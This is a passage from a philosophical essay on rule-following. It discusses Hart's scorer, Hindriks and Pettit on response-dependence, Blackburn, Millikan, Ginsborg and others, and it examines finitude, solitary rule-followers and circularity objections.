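Hindriks does not extend this to everything social. No authority can make a song popular by declaring that it is, because popularity depends on how many people like it. "Murderer" has one sense that applies to anyone who has committed murder, whatever a court decides, and a legal sense whose application depends on the court's ruling.

Holton suggested that in some possible games, a team's score might be whatever the referee judges it to be. Hindriks replies that her *call* matters more than her judgement. If someone bribes her and she calls a goal when she judges that there was none, the score still changes. In a game like this, he says, we can still call her decision a mistake, for example because she failed to notice that a player was offside, but there is no deep sense in which the resulting score is not the real one. In a game whose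 rules determine the real score whatever the referee calls, a goal depends on people's responses only indirectly, because there would be no game unless people accepted its rules.

He adds that a referee who called a goal while the ball was in midfield would not have created one. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the second formula, under which any declaration by the authority would be enough. Even where the referee's call decides whether there is a goal, some rule that she did not make has to limit which calls count.

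The disputed shot therefore counts as a goal in the score, because the people involved accept a rule that gives effect to the referee's calls. As long as they accept that rule, the crowd's disagreement does not change the score. In his doctoral thesis, *Rules & Institutions* (2005), Hindriks separates the conditions for having a status from what the status does. For example, certain pieces of paper count as driving licences, and a licence permits its holder to drive. Similarly, a ball that wholly crosses the line should count as a goal, and a goal adds one to a team's score. The referee's call was mistaken because it added one to the score although the ball had not met the condition for a goal.

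### Hart on the scorer

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that an official's ruling can be final without being infallible. He imagines a game that people first play without a scorer. The players keep count by applying the scoring rule themselves and may have no way to settle disagreements, so they appoint a scorer and make his rulings *final*, which means that nobody can reopen them within the game. The players' own statements of the score no longer have any official force. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can, so his rulings can still be wrong.

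"The score is what the scorer says it is" is therefore true only in the sense that nobody can overturn the scorer's rulings, since he still has a rule to apply. People could invent a different game that had no scoring rule except the scorer's choice. Hart calls it "scorer's discretion" and thinks it might be fun if the scorer chose with some regularity. The players could only try to predict what the scorer would say. The scorer could not make a mistake, and the rule that the score is whatever he says would not help him decide what to say.

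Hart was arguing partly against legal realists, who held that the law is ultimately what judges say it is. Walker (2024) reviews Harper's recent attempt to apply this idea to sport by studying the rules as officials interpret and enforce them. This approach is useful to a coach who wants to know what a certain referee will let a defender do. But the referee cannot use the rules this way, because she would be consulting a prediction of the decision she is trying to make. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of the same book, Hart also dismisses the theory that the rules of a game are "really" directions to the umpire and the scorer, because it distorts the way people use rules. Attackers, for example, are already trying to get the whole ball over the line before any official has said anything.

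In baseball, an official scorer decides matters of judgement, such as whether a batter reached base through a good hit or a fielder's error. The rule, reproduced in the Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, requires him to make a preliminary call before the next batter's turn begins and gives him 24 hours after the game to confirm or revise it. The call is then "final", but a Major League player or club can still ask the Chief Baseball Officer to review it. Such a request makes sense only if the scorer may have got it wrong. A review gives the final decision to someone else, who may also get it wrong.

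*Hart on Judicial Discretion* cites passages in which Hart says that courts have a creative, rule-making function at the margins of the law. He denied only that this turns judging into scorer's discretion. He also accepted that a game can survive a few bad rulings. But if the referee constantly ignored the goal line and the players went along, they would at some point be playing another game, though it would be hard to say when.

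In Hart's view, the goal from the disputed shot stands, but the referee was wrong to give it. Hindriks can agree, because his account explains why her call changed the score, and the scoring rule explains why she should not have made it. Pettit would add that the crowd's shouts are evidence of where the ball was, though weak evidence if most of the crowd sat far away.

### What an authority can fix

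When an accepted rule makes something depend on an official's response, her response can settle it. In football this includes the official score, whether play has stopped and who has to leave the field. She can also decide cases that the rules leave open. Suppose the ball bursts on the line and only half of it goes in. If the rules do not cover this, the referee's ruling may settle it, and the ruling may become part of the rules if other referees follow it. Hindriks similarly holds that when it is unclear whether a law conflicts with the US constitution, an actual Supreme Court ruling can settle the matter, provided that the judges have considered the relevant information with due care and have not taken bribes.

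But if a rule's requirements do not mention an official's decision, she can only apply the rule. Her decision does not settle whether the whole ball crossed the line, whether 68 and 57 make 125 or whether a coat is blue. The football authorities could later change the rule so that half the ball was enough, and could even apply the change to past matches and let the result stand. The referee would still have been wrong by the rule she was trying to apply on the day.

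Even the matters that a referee can settle depend on rules that she cannot fix alone. Her word counts only because other people accept a rule that makes her the referee and understand what she says. If she rules that a burst ball was a goal, her ruling is one more example that fits many rules. The rule might cover every damaged ball, or only a ball that bursts after touching the line. She can rule again when the next case comes up, but until she does, the players can only go on from her earlier ruling in the way that seems right to them. An official's authority therefore cannot explain how people follow basic rules, because they must already be able to follow some to accept and act on her rulings.

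## Views on which other people's responses do not fix the rule

If people must already follow some basic rules before they can accept an official's rulings, perhaps they could follow those rules without anyone else's responses. In *Communalism, correction and nihilistic solitary rule-following arguments*, Knorpp calls the view that only people in a community can follow rules "rule communalism". Itkonen holds this view and Pettit does not.

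Philosophers who reject communalism can still hold that other people help cause rule-following and provide evidence of it. Suppose a girl learns to add at school. Her teacher is a *cause* of her adding as she does, and her classmates' agreement with her answer is *evidence* that she has added correctly. A communalist holds that other people are also a *constituent* of rule-following, so that without them she would not be adding at all, even if her answers were right.

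### Improved dispositional theories

In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) thought a dispositional theory could answer Kripke's objections about finiteness and mistakes. A glass is brittle although there are infinitely many places where it could break. It would break if struck against a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before anyone could get it there. Similarly, a person may be disposed to add by a procedure such as working column by column and carrying. For numbers too long to read out, the answer she "would accept" is the one this procedure would give if she repeated it often enough, whether or not she is disposed to go on that long. Blackburn would meet the extension condition in this way.

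Blackburn deals with mistakes by looking at more of a person's dispositions. A woman who answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19 may also be disposed to withdraw that answer when she checks it. She means the function that fits the answers she would keep after investigating. Blackburn also doubts that anyone could follow a quus-like rule without it showing in other ways. If a bricklayer thinks "add bricks two at a time" means adding two at a time up to 1000 and then four at a time, he may object to the foreman's order straight away, because he can't carry four bricks.

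The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu revised in November 2026, contains two objections to Blackburn's treatment of large numbers. One is that using a procedure is already following a rule. The other, from Boghossian, is that the glass would be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri as it is here, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain, she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

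Blackburn could answer the first objection by breaking the procedure into small dispositions, such as writing 5 and carrying 1 on seeing an 8 above a 7, so that no step requires a large brain. The dispute is about whether someone who could not live to reach the trillionth column has any disposition concerning it. Blackburn thinks that doubting this is like wondering whether a glass is brittle except in places where nobody has struck it. But the cases differ, because a glass could be moved to one of those places intact, while the person would die before finishing the sum.

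The encyclopedia describes a more exact theory, proposed by Jared Warren. To mean addition by "+" is to be *stably* disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of *normal* situations. In a normal situation the person is clearheaded (not drunk or exhausted, for example). The disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. Neither definition mentions meaning. Miller and Sultanescu object that someone could have this disposition and still mean a quus-like function, so that she would very regularly give wrong answers. Warren can reply that his theory rules this out, because having the disposition is meaning addition. That reply is consistent, but the sceptic wants to know why we should accept a theory that makes sums the right answers.

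David Lewis tried to supply a reason of this kind. He thought some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that their instances really resemble one another. Adding is more natural than quadding, whose definition has an extra "or" in it, so adding is the better candidate for what someone means when their behaviour fits both. This would settle the correct answer to every sum at once. Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from facts about naturalness. James Shaw has recently defended a version that replaces Lewis's metaphysics with the everyday idea of the most regular and uniform way to continue.

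None of these theories treats the community as part of what fixes the rule. Other people help cause a person's dispositions by teaching her, and their disagreement may be evidence that she is not at her best. Blackburn adds that appealing to the community would not solve the problem of large numbers, because a community's dispositions are finite too.

Pettit also starts from one person's inclination and asks where it leads in good conditions, so he differs from Warren mainly over how to identify those conditions. A clear head would not have helped Anna under the street lamp. Warren could add good lighting to his conditions for colour words, but on Pettit's view any such list would probably remain incomplete. *A Modest Solution to the Problem of Rule-Following* offers a more cautious response-dependence theory that does use substantial specifications of normal conditions. However, it applies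 only to response-dependent concepts, for which finiteness is a less pressing problem, so it does not cover Kripke's own example of addition.

### Biological function as the standard

Ruth Millikan looks for the standard in the past. A heart is supposed to pump blood even if it is too diseased to do so, because pumping blood explains why hearts have survived. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), she applies this idea to rules. When a male hoverfly detects something that looks like a female, he turns onto a course that will intercept it. He does not know he is doing this, but his ancestors reproduced because they did it.

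A sceptic can invent a deviant rule for the male hoverfly. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes (2011), he should intercept females in the usual way but destroy himself if the angular velocity falls within a narrow range that has never occurred. Every successful chase so far fits this "quoverfly" rule too. Millikan answers that conforming to it does not explain why hoverflies caught females. Pelland (2019) points out in *Grounding Normativity in Biology* that the explanation is no worse without the self-destruction clause. The rule that remains also covers speeds no hoverfly has met, which is how Millikan would satisfy the extension condition. But a rule restricted to the speeds hoverflies have met would explain their past success just as well. Millikan therefore has to prefer the more general explanation, and this preference plays part of the role that naturalness plays for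 Lewis.

Addition is a harder case because answering 125 to 68 + 57 didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. Millikan says that new purposes can come from old ones through learning. A circus poodle can learn to ride a tricycle because it inherited learning mechanisms that helped its ancestors survive, though those ancestors never rode tricycles. She thinks human intentions have a similar source. When I intend to add, something has to make my representation of the rule guide me one way rather than another. If that were a further intention, there would be a regress, but it can be a biological purpose that I don't represent.

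Pelland tries to fill in the details using research on how animals and infants deal with quantity. The *approximate number system* registers roughly how many things there are, and becomes less precise as the number grows. The *object-file system* tracks up to four objects at a time. Both appear to be innate and very old. Pelland argues that people learn to count by associating number words with what such systems represent, and learn to add by counting, and that evolution has therefore ruled out quounting and quadding at the most basic level. He admits that psychologists have not settled how exact numbers develop from these beginnings. This gap matters because a system that gives rough estimates of large quantities cannot by itself distinguish addition from a function whose values are one higher for large numbers. Learning has to supply that distinction, starting from finitely many examples.

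Martin Kusch objects that biological standards are norms only metaphorically, because no authority introduced them or punishes departures from them. Pelland replies that this objection assumes norms come from authorities, and that it leaves the first social norms unexplained, since people could not have set up every social norm by following an earlier one. He seems right about this, and the point counts against Itkonen more than against Pettit, whose genealogy is an attempt to explain how creatures without rules could come to have them.

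Millikan treats other people as part of the environment that learning mechanisms adapt to, so their role is causal. Pettit can accept that biological function determines when the hoverfly has gone wrong. But the hoverfly, like his pigeon, is not trying to conform to any standard, so it does not meet the guidance condition.

### The solitary rule-follower

Blackburn borrows an example from Michael Dummett in which a man who has lived alone on an island since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it. He can do it whenever he likes, though perhaps only with the help of diagrams he has made. It is natural to say that he is following rules. Kripke would allow us to say so, because we are then taking the man into our community and judging him by our standards. Blackburn answers that we use our own standards to judge anything we describe, including when we say that there is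 a tree on the island, and we still think the tree would be there if nobody had ever thought about it. Likewise, the man can solve the cube whatever we think of him.

Blackburn's main argument is that a community has no resources that a solitary person lacks. Someone who doubts that I mean today what I meant yesterday can equally doubt that you mean what I mean. Blackburn says the members of a community are related to one another much as the successive moments of one person's life are. If a community can answer the sceptic by saying "we see one another as following the same rule", a solitary person can say the same of his earlier self. The community could do better only if agreement with others were itself the standard of correctness, as in an orchestra where a player is wrong because her note clashes with everybody else's, but Kripke himself denied that agreement is what makes a sum correct.

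Itkonen argued that a solitary person who wanted to check whether he was wrong could only consult the same memory again. Wittgenstein imagined someone who writes a sign in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation, and Blackburn points out that nothing in this story depends on whether the diarist classifies his sensations correctly. If the diarist instead used his entries to predict when the sensation would return, failed predictions would give him a reason to suspect some of them, and he could no longer think that whatever seems right to him is right. The cube is an even better check, because its sides either come out in single colours or they don't. These checks are not conclusive, since a prediction may fail because of a bad theory and not a misused sign, but people who check one another's judgements face the same uncertainty.

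Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, thinks that Kripke made the community look indispensable by concentrating on sums with numerals. Children learn numbers by counting things. Someone counting oranges may skip one, or count one twice, and say "oops" when she notices. Azzouni thinks this openness to correction is essential. A person who always makes slips in arithmetic can understand it as well as a brilliant calculator, but a person who could never come to see her slips as mistakes would not fully understand it. A castaway could presumably meet this requirement by counting his coconuts again. Azzouni largely accepts Kripke's case against dispositions, so he offers a sceptical solution of his own rather than a fact that refutes the sceptic. His solution keeps truth conditions and does not favour the community's standards over the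 individual's. In later work he describes private languages that would enable solitary islanders to survive and flourish.

Pettit and Haukioja, who both defend response-dependence, agree with much of this. Pettit allows one person's judgements at different times to correct each other, as when Anna's judgement in the morning conflicts with her judgement the night before. Haukioja concludes that someone isolated from birth could take part in a practice of correction by themselves. On their versions, the responses that fix a rule could all belong to one person, and other people would mainly provide more evidence. The solitary rule-follower is therefore a counterexample to Itkonen's account but not to response-dependence in general.

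Pettit's remaining reservation is about how likely solitary rule-following is. When Anna's two judgements conflict, she has to assume that she was trying to pick out the same property both times. A person who had never been taught, or had to act with others, could easily drop that assumption and use the word differently from then on, like the humanoids who call off their hunt. The man with the cube wants to solve it, which keeps him from doing this. It is less obvious what would keep a solitary person from changing how they use a word for blue.

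### Meaning as a fact that needs no further analysis

The theories of Warren and Millikan are *reductive*, because they try to say what it is to mean addition without mentioning meaning. *Non-reductive* views give up this aim. They hold that what makes it true that you mean addition is simply the fact that you mean addition, and that this fact cannot be described in other terms. The extension condition then presents no special difficulty, because you mean addition, and the addition function gives 125 for 68 and 57.

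Kripke called this reply "desperate" and said it left the nature of the state completely mysterious. Boghossian answers that Kripke never shows what is wrong with a state of this kind. The sceptic rejects other candidates because they fail to determine correct use, but he can't reject this one for that reason. Many philosophers accept that some facts are basic, and Kripke needs an argument that facts about meaning could not be among them. Boghossian finds it implausible that the meanings of words are basic, since these seem to depend on what speakers think and intend. He thinks instead that the contents of thoughts cannot be reduced.

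Boghossian described the resulting conception of meaning in 1989 as realist, non-reductionist and judgement-independent, and did not think it obviously ruled out private language. He therefore gives the community no role in constituting meaning, though it may causally influence what people think. He has since drawn a stronger conclusion from Kripke's point about finitude: if meaning is determinate, two people could be alike in every non-semantic respect, including all their dispositions, and still mean different functions. Many would regard that as a reason to doubt the theory. Not all non-reductionists accept this conclusion, since one can deny that meaning can be explained in other terms without thinking that it could vary independently of everything else.

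John McDowell rejects the sceptic's assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before anything can accord or conflict with it. He thinks this assumption produces the paradox. Someone brought up with signposts goes the way the post points without interpreting it. For McDowell, training in a shared custom is part of what makes such understanding possible, so his non-reductionism gives the community a much larger role than Boghossian's does. Claudine Verheggen takes a position between them. She holds that a person must have communicated with someone else about the world they share to have standards of correctness, but need not mean by her words what any community means.

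It is difficult to give the community this role without making facts depend on its verdicts. McDowell (1984) complained that Wright's reading of Wittgenstein leads to "a kind of idealism", with effects far beyond mathematics. Dodd (2022), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, makes a similar complaint against McDowell. He describes McDowell as looking for a middle way between two extreme views of what makes it true that a rule requires a certain response. On one, our reaction to the case makes it true. On the other, which Dodd calls hard platonism, reality does so by making one continuation absolutely the simplest or most natural. Dodd argues that McDowell's middle way still gives us too large a role, because it involves us even in the fact that diamonds are hard. He thinks all three positions wrongly suppose that something outside a rule must ground what the rule requires.

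Dodd is persuasive about rules by themselves. It would be odd to ask what makes "add 2" require 1002 after 1000, as if it might have required 1004. But this doesn't tell us what makes "add 2" the rule Wittgenstein's teacher had in mind. Kripke's sceptic can accept everything Dodd says about addition and still ask why you count as following it.

Guidance is also a problem for non-reductionists. Boghossian and Wright have argued that calling the state basic does not explain how it guides anyone, because the regress of inferences that Wright found in the castling example would still arise. Miller replies that a person trained in a practice applies its rules directly, without inference. Whether such training succeeds depends on human beings being naturally alike. In his 2024 book, Miller holds that to understand "+" is to intend to use it in accordance with the relevant standard, and that it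 is a primitive fact that this intention concerns addition.

Pettit is closer to these philosophers than to Warren or Millikan. He takes the contents of beliefs and intentions for granted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia classifies his 1990 paper as a form of non-reductionism on which at least some rule-following requires communal interaction. But he thinks McDowell and Miller stop explaining too soon. Someone who says only that a trained person sees what a rule requires has not explained how the training makes one rule salient, or how two trained people should proceed when they see different things. Pettit tries to explain these with his accounts of exemplification and correction, and a non-reductionist could accept both accounts without thinking that they reduce meaning to something else.

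### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

Hannah Ginsborg thinks there is something more basic than meaning that is already normative. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos by hearing others do it. The child gets to 40 and confidently says 42, and someone asks whether she should have said 43. She may not know that each number is two more than the last, or even understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" But she will probably be surprised and insist that 42 comes next.

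Ginsborg accepts the child's view that 42 is appropriate to what she has said so far, even though the child has not grasped any rule that it fits. Ginsborg calls this appropriateness *primitive normativity*. Kripke had assumed that you can be confident you ought to say 125 only because you are confident of what you meant by "plus". Ginsborg disagrees, holding that you are entitled to think 125 is the appropriate response given the sums you have done before, whatever you meant by "plus".

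Ginsborg contrasts the child with a parrot that has learned to say "green" when it sees something green. Both go on from their training as they do because of their natures. The child also has a sense that its response is appropriate, which the parrot lacks, though this sense does not explain *why* the child says 42. On her view, to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to take it to be appropriate in this primitive way. If you forget to carry and answer 115 when asked for 68 + 57, you have made a mistake because you did not do what you are disposed to regard as appropriate. The parrot can also fail to do what it is disposed to do, but it has no attitude that would make this failure a mistake.

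Ginsborg's account has an advantage in explaining how children acquire rules. If a child needed the rule "add 2" before she could see 42 as right after 40, she could not learn that rule by practising counting. If she only produced the numbers as a parrot might, without seeing them as right, it would be unclear why practice should ever lead her to grasp a rule. Other people help cause this learning by giving examples and encouragement, but they do not make 42 appropriate. Ginsborg differs here from Robert Brandom, who also explains meaning by norms but thinks that people institute them by holding one another to commitments.

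One objection concerns a child to whom 43 seems just as appropriate as 42 does to another child. Ginsborg replies that our intuition that 42 comes next outweighs any theoretical thought that the two children's claims are equally good, even though no neutral principle would settle the matter. She takes the same line about a prodigy who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 30, 32, 126, 128. This series does fit a rule, since it lists the numbers on either side of each Mersenne prime (a prime that is one less than a power of two). But Ginsborg says that the prodigy, unlike a child who says 10, owes us an explanation. She is open about where her justification ends, though a sceptic will notice that it ends with how the series strikes *us*.

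Miller (2019) argues in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* that Ginsborg does not deal adequately with finitude and is wrong to deny that understanding an expression guides its use. Ginsborg relies on the idea that dispositions can cover infinitely many sums, which she defends elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that a pattern of responses that people take to be appropriate may still fit more than one rule. If so, adding a normative attitude to a disposition does not help satisfy the extension condition, and Ginsborg's account meets that condition no better than Blackburn's.

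A defender of Pettit could reply by pointing to mistakes. A woman who forgets to carry will usually feel, as she writes 115, that it is the appropriate answer. Ginsborg can say that the woman is not *disposed* to regard 115 as appropriate, because something has interfered with her disposition. But Ginsborg then needs to distinguish the interference from the disposition, which is what Pettit's favourable conditions are meant to do. Ginsborg's child also resembles Pettit's humanoids before they have discovered error. When another child says 43, she need not think at first that he has made a mistake, only that 43 does not fit as 42 does. Pettit would say that she is not yet following a rule, whereas Ginsborg thinks that a child who reliably counts by twos with this sense of what fits already grasps one.

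## Can shared responses single out one rule without circularity?

Pettit uses favourable conditions to separate a person's inclination from whatever interferes with it. He claims that without interference the inclination matches one rule, and that the person follows this rule. But some rules seem to cover cases about which nobody would have any inclination, however good the conditions. It may also be impossible to describe the conditions, or to settle a disagreement, without relying on the rule itself or on others like it.

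### Sums that no community could do

Kripke's quaddition differs from addition once either number reaches 57, and any schoolchild's dispositions rule it out. To challenge a whole community, a sceptic needs a function that differs from addition only where nobody could respond. Choosing very large numbers isn't enough. Nobody could write out a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, but anyone can double this number by changing the 1 to a 2 in this description.

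Most numbers of that length have no short description, though. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10^(2 × 10⁸⁰) descriptions of up to 10⁸⁰ symbols, and there are nearly 10^(10¹⁰⁰) numbers with 10¹⁰⁰ digits. Almost all of them therefore have no description that anyone could write. Call a sum *reachable* if some person or group could ever work it out, with any equipment they could build. The sceptic can then define a function for the whole community:

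x ⊞ y = x + y, if the sum of x and y is reachable

x ⊞ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer anyone will ever give fits both functions. So does every answer people would give after resting, checking their work or consulting their neighbours, because none of these steps would let them reach the sums on which the functions differ. Hindriks (2005), in *Rules & Institutions*, concludes that Pettit's favourable conditions are irrelevant here. Pettit identifies those conditions by how people resolve disagreements, and people never disagree about a sum that cannot come up.

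One might reply that people also agree on general statements, such as "Adding one to a number always gives a bigger number". This is false of ⊞, which gives 5 when one adds 1 to a number that nobody could describe. Two general statements are enough to fix addition for every pair of numbers:

x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

But they do so only if people who accept them "for every number" really mean every number. The sceptic can suggest that the community uses "every number" only for numbers in reachable sums, and its use of that phrase is as limited as its use of "+".

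Another reply appeals to what people would say if their capacities were greater. Kripke objected that a person with a vastly bigger brain might go mad. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* points out that even someone who stayed sane might answer by "skaddition", a function that matches addition over an initial range and then differs from it.

The same could happen to a community. Suppose our descendants have enormous memories and very long lives. One group goes on carrying from column to column, however long the numbers. In another group, very long numbers all begin to look alike, and everyone answers 5. Both groups are calm and sincere, and both started from our present responses. To say that the first group has extended our capacity and the second has lost it, we must assume that ours was a capacity to add, which is what the sceptic asked us to show.

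According to Hindriks, Pettit answers that scientists rely on idealisations too. The volume of a gas is inversely proportional to its pressure only under ideal conditions, and a sceptic who rejected all such laws would have to reject most of science. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to idealisation as such. But physicists have a theory of how a gas would behave if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people would answer if they had no limits.

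A better reply is that a community could give each column of a sum to a different person, so that nobody needs a bigger brain or a longer life. Blackburn could also break the sum into small steps, but one person still had to live long enough to repeat them. Dividing up the columns still doesn't explain why all the digits together count as the answer to the sum. On a rival rule, the columns give the answer only when there are few enough for somebody to finish, and no response to a single column counts against that rule. People's responses can therefore fix the steps of addition but not how far the steps go on, so the objection from finitude succeeds for addition.

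*A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* proposes a different repair. To mean addition, a person need only be disposed to give the sums of numbers she could in principle grasp, provided that addition is the simplest function that fits those answers. This excludes ⊞, which responses alone could not do, but it relies on simplicity to do so, much as Lewis's theory relies on naturalness.

Finitude is much less of a problem for colour. Hindriks argues that a normal observer looking at a red object on Alpha Centauri in good light would judge it to be red. The same is true of red objects that existed before any observers did. Such journeys may be impossible, but imagining them only requires moving the observer, not changing how she thinks. This also helps with Boghossian's worry that someone who says "horse" might mean *nearby horse*. If she would call a distant horse a horse when she stood next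 to it, her dispositions do not fit the narrower meaning. A sceptic may wonder whether she would keep those dispositions after the journey, but one could also wonder whether a glass would stay brittle.

### Are favourable conditions just the ones in which people are right?

If "favourable conditions" only means "whatever conditions lead people to the right answer", Pettit's biconditional is empty, because the same formula would hold even for the age of a fossil.

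One alternative is to list the conditions. Hindriks reports Wright's full list for red. The observer must be attentive, have typical eyesight and no other cognitive malfunction, know which object she is judging, see it in plain view in the light of a cloudy summer noon, and have no doubt that all these conditions hold.

Pettit objects that a list of conditions would leave out undiscovered hindrances. This objection applies more to a list of bad conditions than to Wright's list, which describes good ones. For example, someone in 1800 who insisted on cloudy daylight would have excluded sodium lamps without having heard of them. Pettit also thinks that a list would allow people to avoid mistakes altogether. Hindriks replies that people can follow a rule without knowing the list, and that those who know it may apply it wrongly.

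A more serious problem is that a list with real content may be false. Embers that glow red at night can look grey at noon. Many stars are red, but nobody can see them in cloudy daylight. We could add clauses for embers and stars, but only by relying on our knowledge that they are red. The longer the list grew, the harder it would be to believe that people could know it just by understanding the word "red". Most words have no list at all. Hindriks, whose theory in *A Modest Solution to the Problem of Rule-Following* depends on such lists, admits that philosophers have produced only a limited number. It is hard to imagine a list for "game" that did not mention games.

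Pettit instead defines hindrances by their role, as the factors people should discount in order to agree best, over the long term, in using a word for the property it now ascribes. Hindriks first criticises an earlier version of this idea, on which favourable conditions are those that survive people's negotiations over their disagreements. He objects that the outcome of a negotiation may be wrong, and that there is no reason to prefer later outcomes to earlier ones. If the long-run outcome decides what counts as red, the answer may depend on when a meteorite happens to wipe out the human race.

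These objections are not decisive. Pettit's later version concerns what *would* produce the most agreement, so it does not matter when human history ends. We can also have a reason to prefer a later verdict. When Anna and Ben took the coat indoors, they found that the lamp could make a blue coat look black. If the coat had been black, nothing about the indoor light would have explained why it looked blue.

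Hindriks also objects that the later version refers to *expected* agreement. He thinks expectations presuppose rule-following because they are mental states with content. But Pettit takes the content of mental states for granted, and "expected" could mean "probable", whether or not anyone has worked out the probability.

Boghossian's suspicion that Pettit's test is circular is harder to answer. Suppose a visitor hears villagers use the word "brell". From across the valley they all call a cliff brell, but at its foot they all deny that it is. If "brell" describes a shape, standing too close has misled them, but if it describes a texture, standing too far away has. So the visitor needs to know what the word means to identify the hindrance, and needs to identify the hindrance to work out what the word means.

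The visitor might notice that the villagers walk back across the valley whenever they disagree, which suggests that the word describes a shape. But Boghossian points out that people may be wrong about which conditions suit their own words, so their habits of correction cannot settle the matter. Those habits could still help settle it. The visitor could choose the meaning and the hindrances together, as the pair that makes best sense of everything the villagers say and do. Two unknowns can each depend on the other and still have definite values. For example, if x = 10 − y and y = x − 4, then x is 7 and y is 3.

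However, more than one combination of property and hindrances can fit the villagers' responses. "Brell" might describe a shape in cliffs that somebody will look at and a texture in all the others, with the hindrances chosen to fit. Pettit's best answer is that a hindrance disturbs the *causal contact* between a property and people's responses to it. The cliff's shape, not the mixed property, causes the villagers' responses from across the valley. Hindriks thinks this answer revives the worry about circularity, and we do need to know which property is in question before we can say that something has disturbed our contact with it. But requiring causal contact at least excludes properties that play no part in producing the responses.

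So Pettit's biconditional is not empty for words like "blue" and "brell". His account singles out a rule for them using both people's responses and a property in the world, which suits his realism. It cannot use such a property for addition, because numbers do not cause anything.

### Do people need rules to settle a disagreement?

Pettit says Miller suggested to him that his explanation might be circular because it presupposed the ability to follow rules. One obvious place to look for this circularity is in how the humanoids settle disagreements. Two humanoids who disagree about whether an animal is a tigroo have to notice that their responses conflict. If they consult the others, they have to tell which side has more support. If they blame the long grass, they have to recognise that grass can hide an animal's markings. If each of these abilities involved following a rule, Pettit's explanation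 would presuppose the rule-following it is meant to explain.

Pettit answers that the humanoids' assumptions are built into their practice, so the hunters don't have to think them. Hesitating, looking again and turning to the others could be as automatic as the pigeon's response to a triangle.

Hindriks makes a similar move to stop a regress in his own theory. Wright's conditions for judging red things mention light, attention and eyesight, but Hindriks argues that people need only *proto-concepts* of these, not full concepts, before they can have the concept of red. A child can be sensitive to bad light, for example, before there is any definite right or wrong way for her to apply a concept of light.

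This is a good answer to the charge that Pettit's story begins with the ability it is supposed to explain, because explaining a complex ability by simpler ones is not circular. But it does not show that the humanoids' practice contains the particular assumptions Pettit ascribes to them. The hunters' dispositions fit the assumption that they share a single kind of animal, but also the assumption that they share a kind only among the animals they will actually meet, just as our sums fit both addition and ⊞.

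Pettit can say that he takes the content of such assumptions for granted, as he does with beliefs. That is consistent, but it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic. Pettit seems to accept this. In a passage from 1990 that Hindriks quotes, he concedes that people who follow a rule assume their disposition fits just one rule, and that they can never justify this assumption.

Boghossian finds a different circularity in the claim that people follow a rule only if they *intend* to conform to it. Suppose a woman intends to answer every email as soon as she receives it. When a message arrives, she has to infer that she should answer it now, and that inference relies on modus ponens. If she also follows modus ponens by intending to conform to it, she faces the same regress that Wright found in the castling example. In 1989 Boghossian thought that following a rule must be intentional, but he gave up that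 view because of this regress. He also notes that people seem to follow rules of syntax that linguists still can't state without counterexamples, and it is hard to see how anyone could intend to conform to those.

Pettit can stop the regress by denying that every application of a rule involves an inference. On his account, a hunter recognises a tigroo as directly as a practised person ties a shoelace. Pettit would have to say that people can apply modus ponens just as directly. This is plausible for an adult who knows that arguments can go wrong and is ready to check them, but not for a small child who draws simple conclusions before she could intend to conform to anything.

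Pettit could say that the child's early inferences are reflexes, like those he calls "robotic", and that she does not follow rules in making them. Boghossian is attracted to the view that people have justified beliefs because they follow the right rules of reasoning. If that view is right, either the child's conclusions are unjustified or she follows rules without intending to. Pettit can avoid this choice by allowing that a reflex inference may be justified, but he would then have to give up some of his apparent sympathy for the idea that justification depends on following rules.

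### Can an inclination make examples stand for one rule?

According to Pettit, a child's inclination makes examples stand for one of the many rules they fit. But her inclination may not single out one rule, because more than one may also fit everything she is inclined to say. When Pettit says that the child follows *the* rule that her inclination matches in favourable conditions, he assumes that there is only one.

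The problem can arise even when finitude is not an issue. Suppose a child learns a new word from examples of triangles with three equal sides. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so in any conditions her inclination will match a rule about sides and a rule about angles equally well. The extension condition therefore cannot distinguish the two rules. They differ in how they would guide her if she were unsure about a triangle. One would lead her to measure its sides and the other its angles.

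Pettit says that a pigeon trained with triangular doors believes that a door is triangular *or* that it has some equivalent property. He could say the same of the child until she learns to talk about and measure sides and angles. That seems right, but then her other abilities, rather than her inclination to apply the word, determine which rule she follows.

Pettit's paint card also suggests that inclinations are not enough to determine what an example stands for. A customer choosing paint treats the card as an example of a colour, but someone with the same eyesight who is choosing materials for a model might treat it as an example of thickness. People's purposes, and the ways they would check a doubtful case, seem to matter too. Responses are still essential, because examples would not stand for any rule for the child without an inclination to go on, but Pettit overstates their role in determining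 the rule.

Boghossian makes the opposite objection, that the inclinations in Pettit's account are unnecessary. The intention to answer every email as soon as it arrives is already an intention to follow a rule of the form "If C, do A". If we grant that a person can have intentions, we have granted that she can have this one. Boghossian does not see why she should need examples and an inclination in order to pick out the rule for addition when she can simply intend to give the sum of any two numbers.

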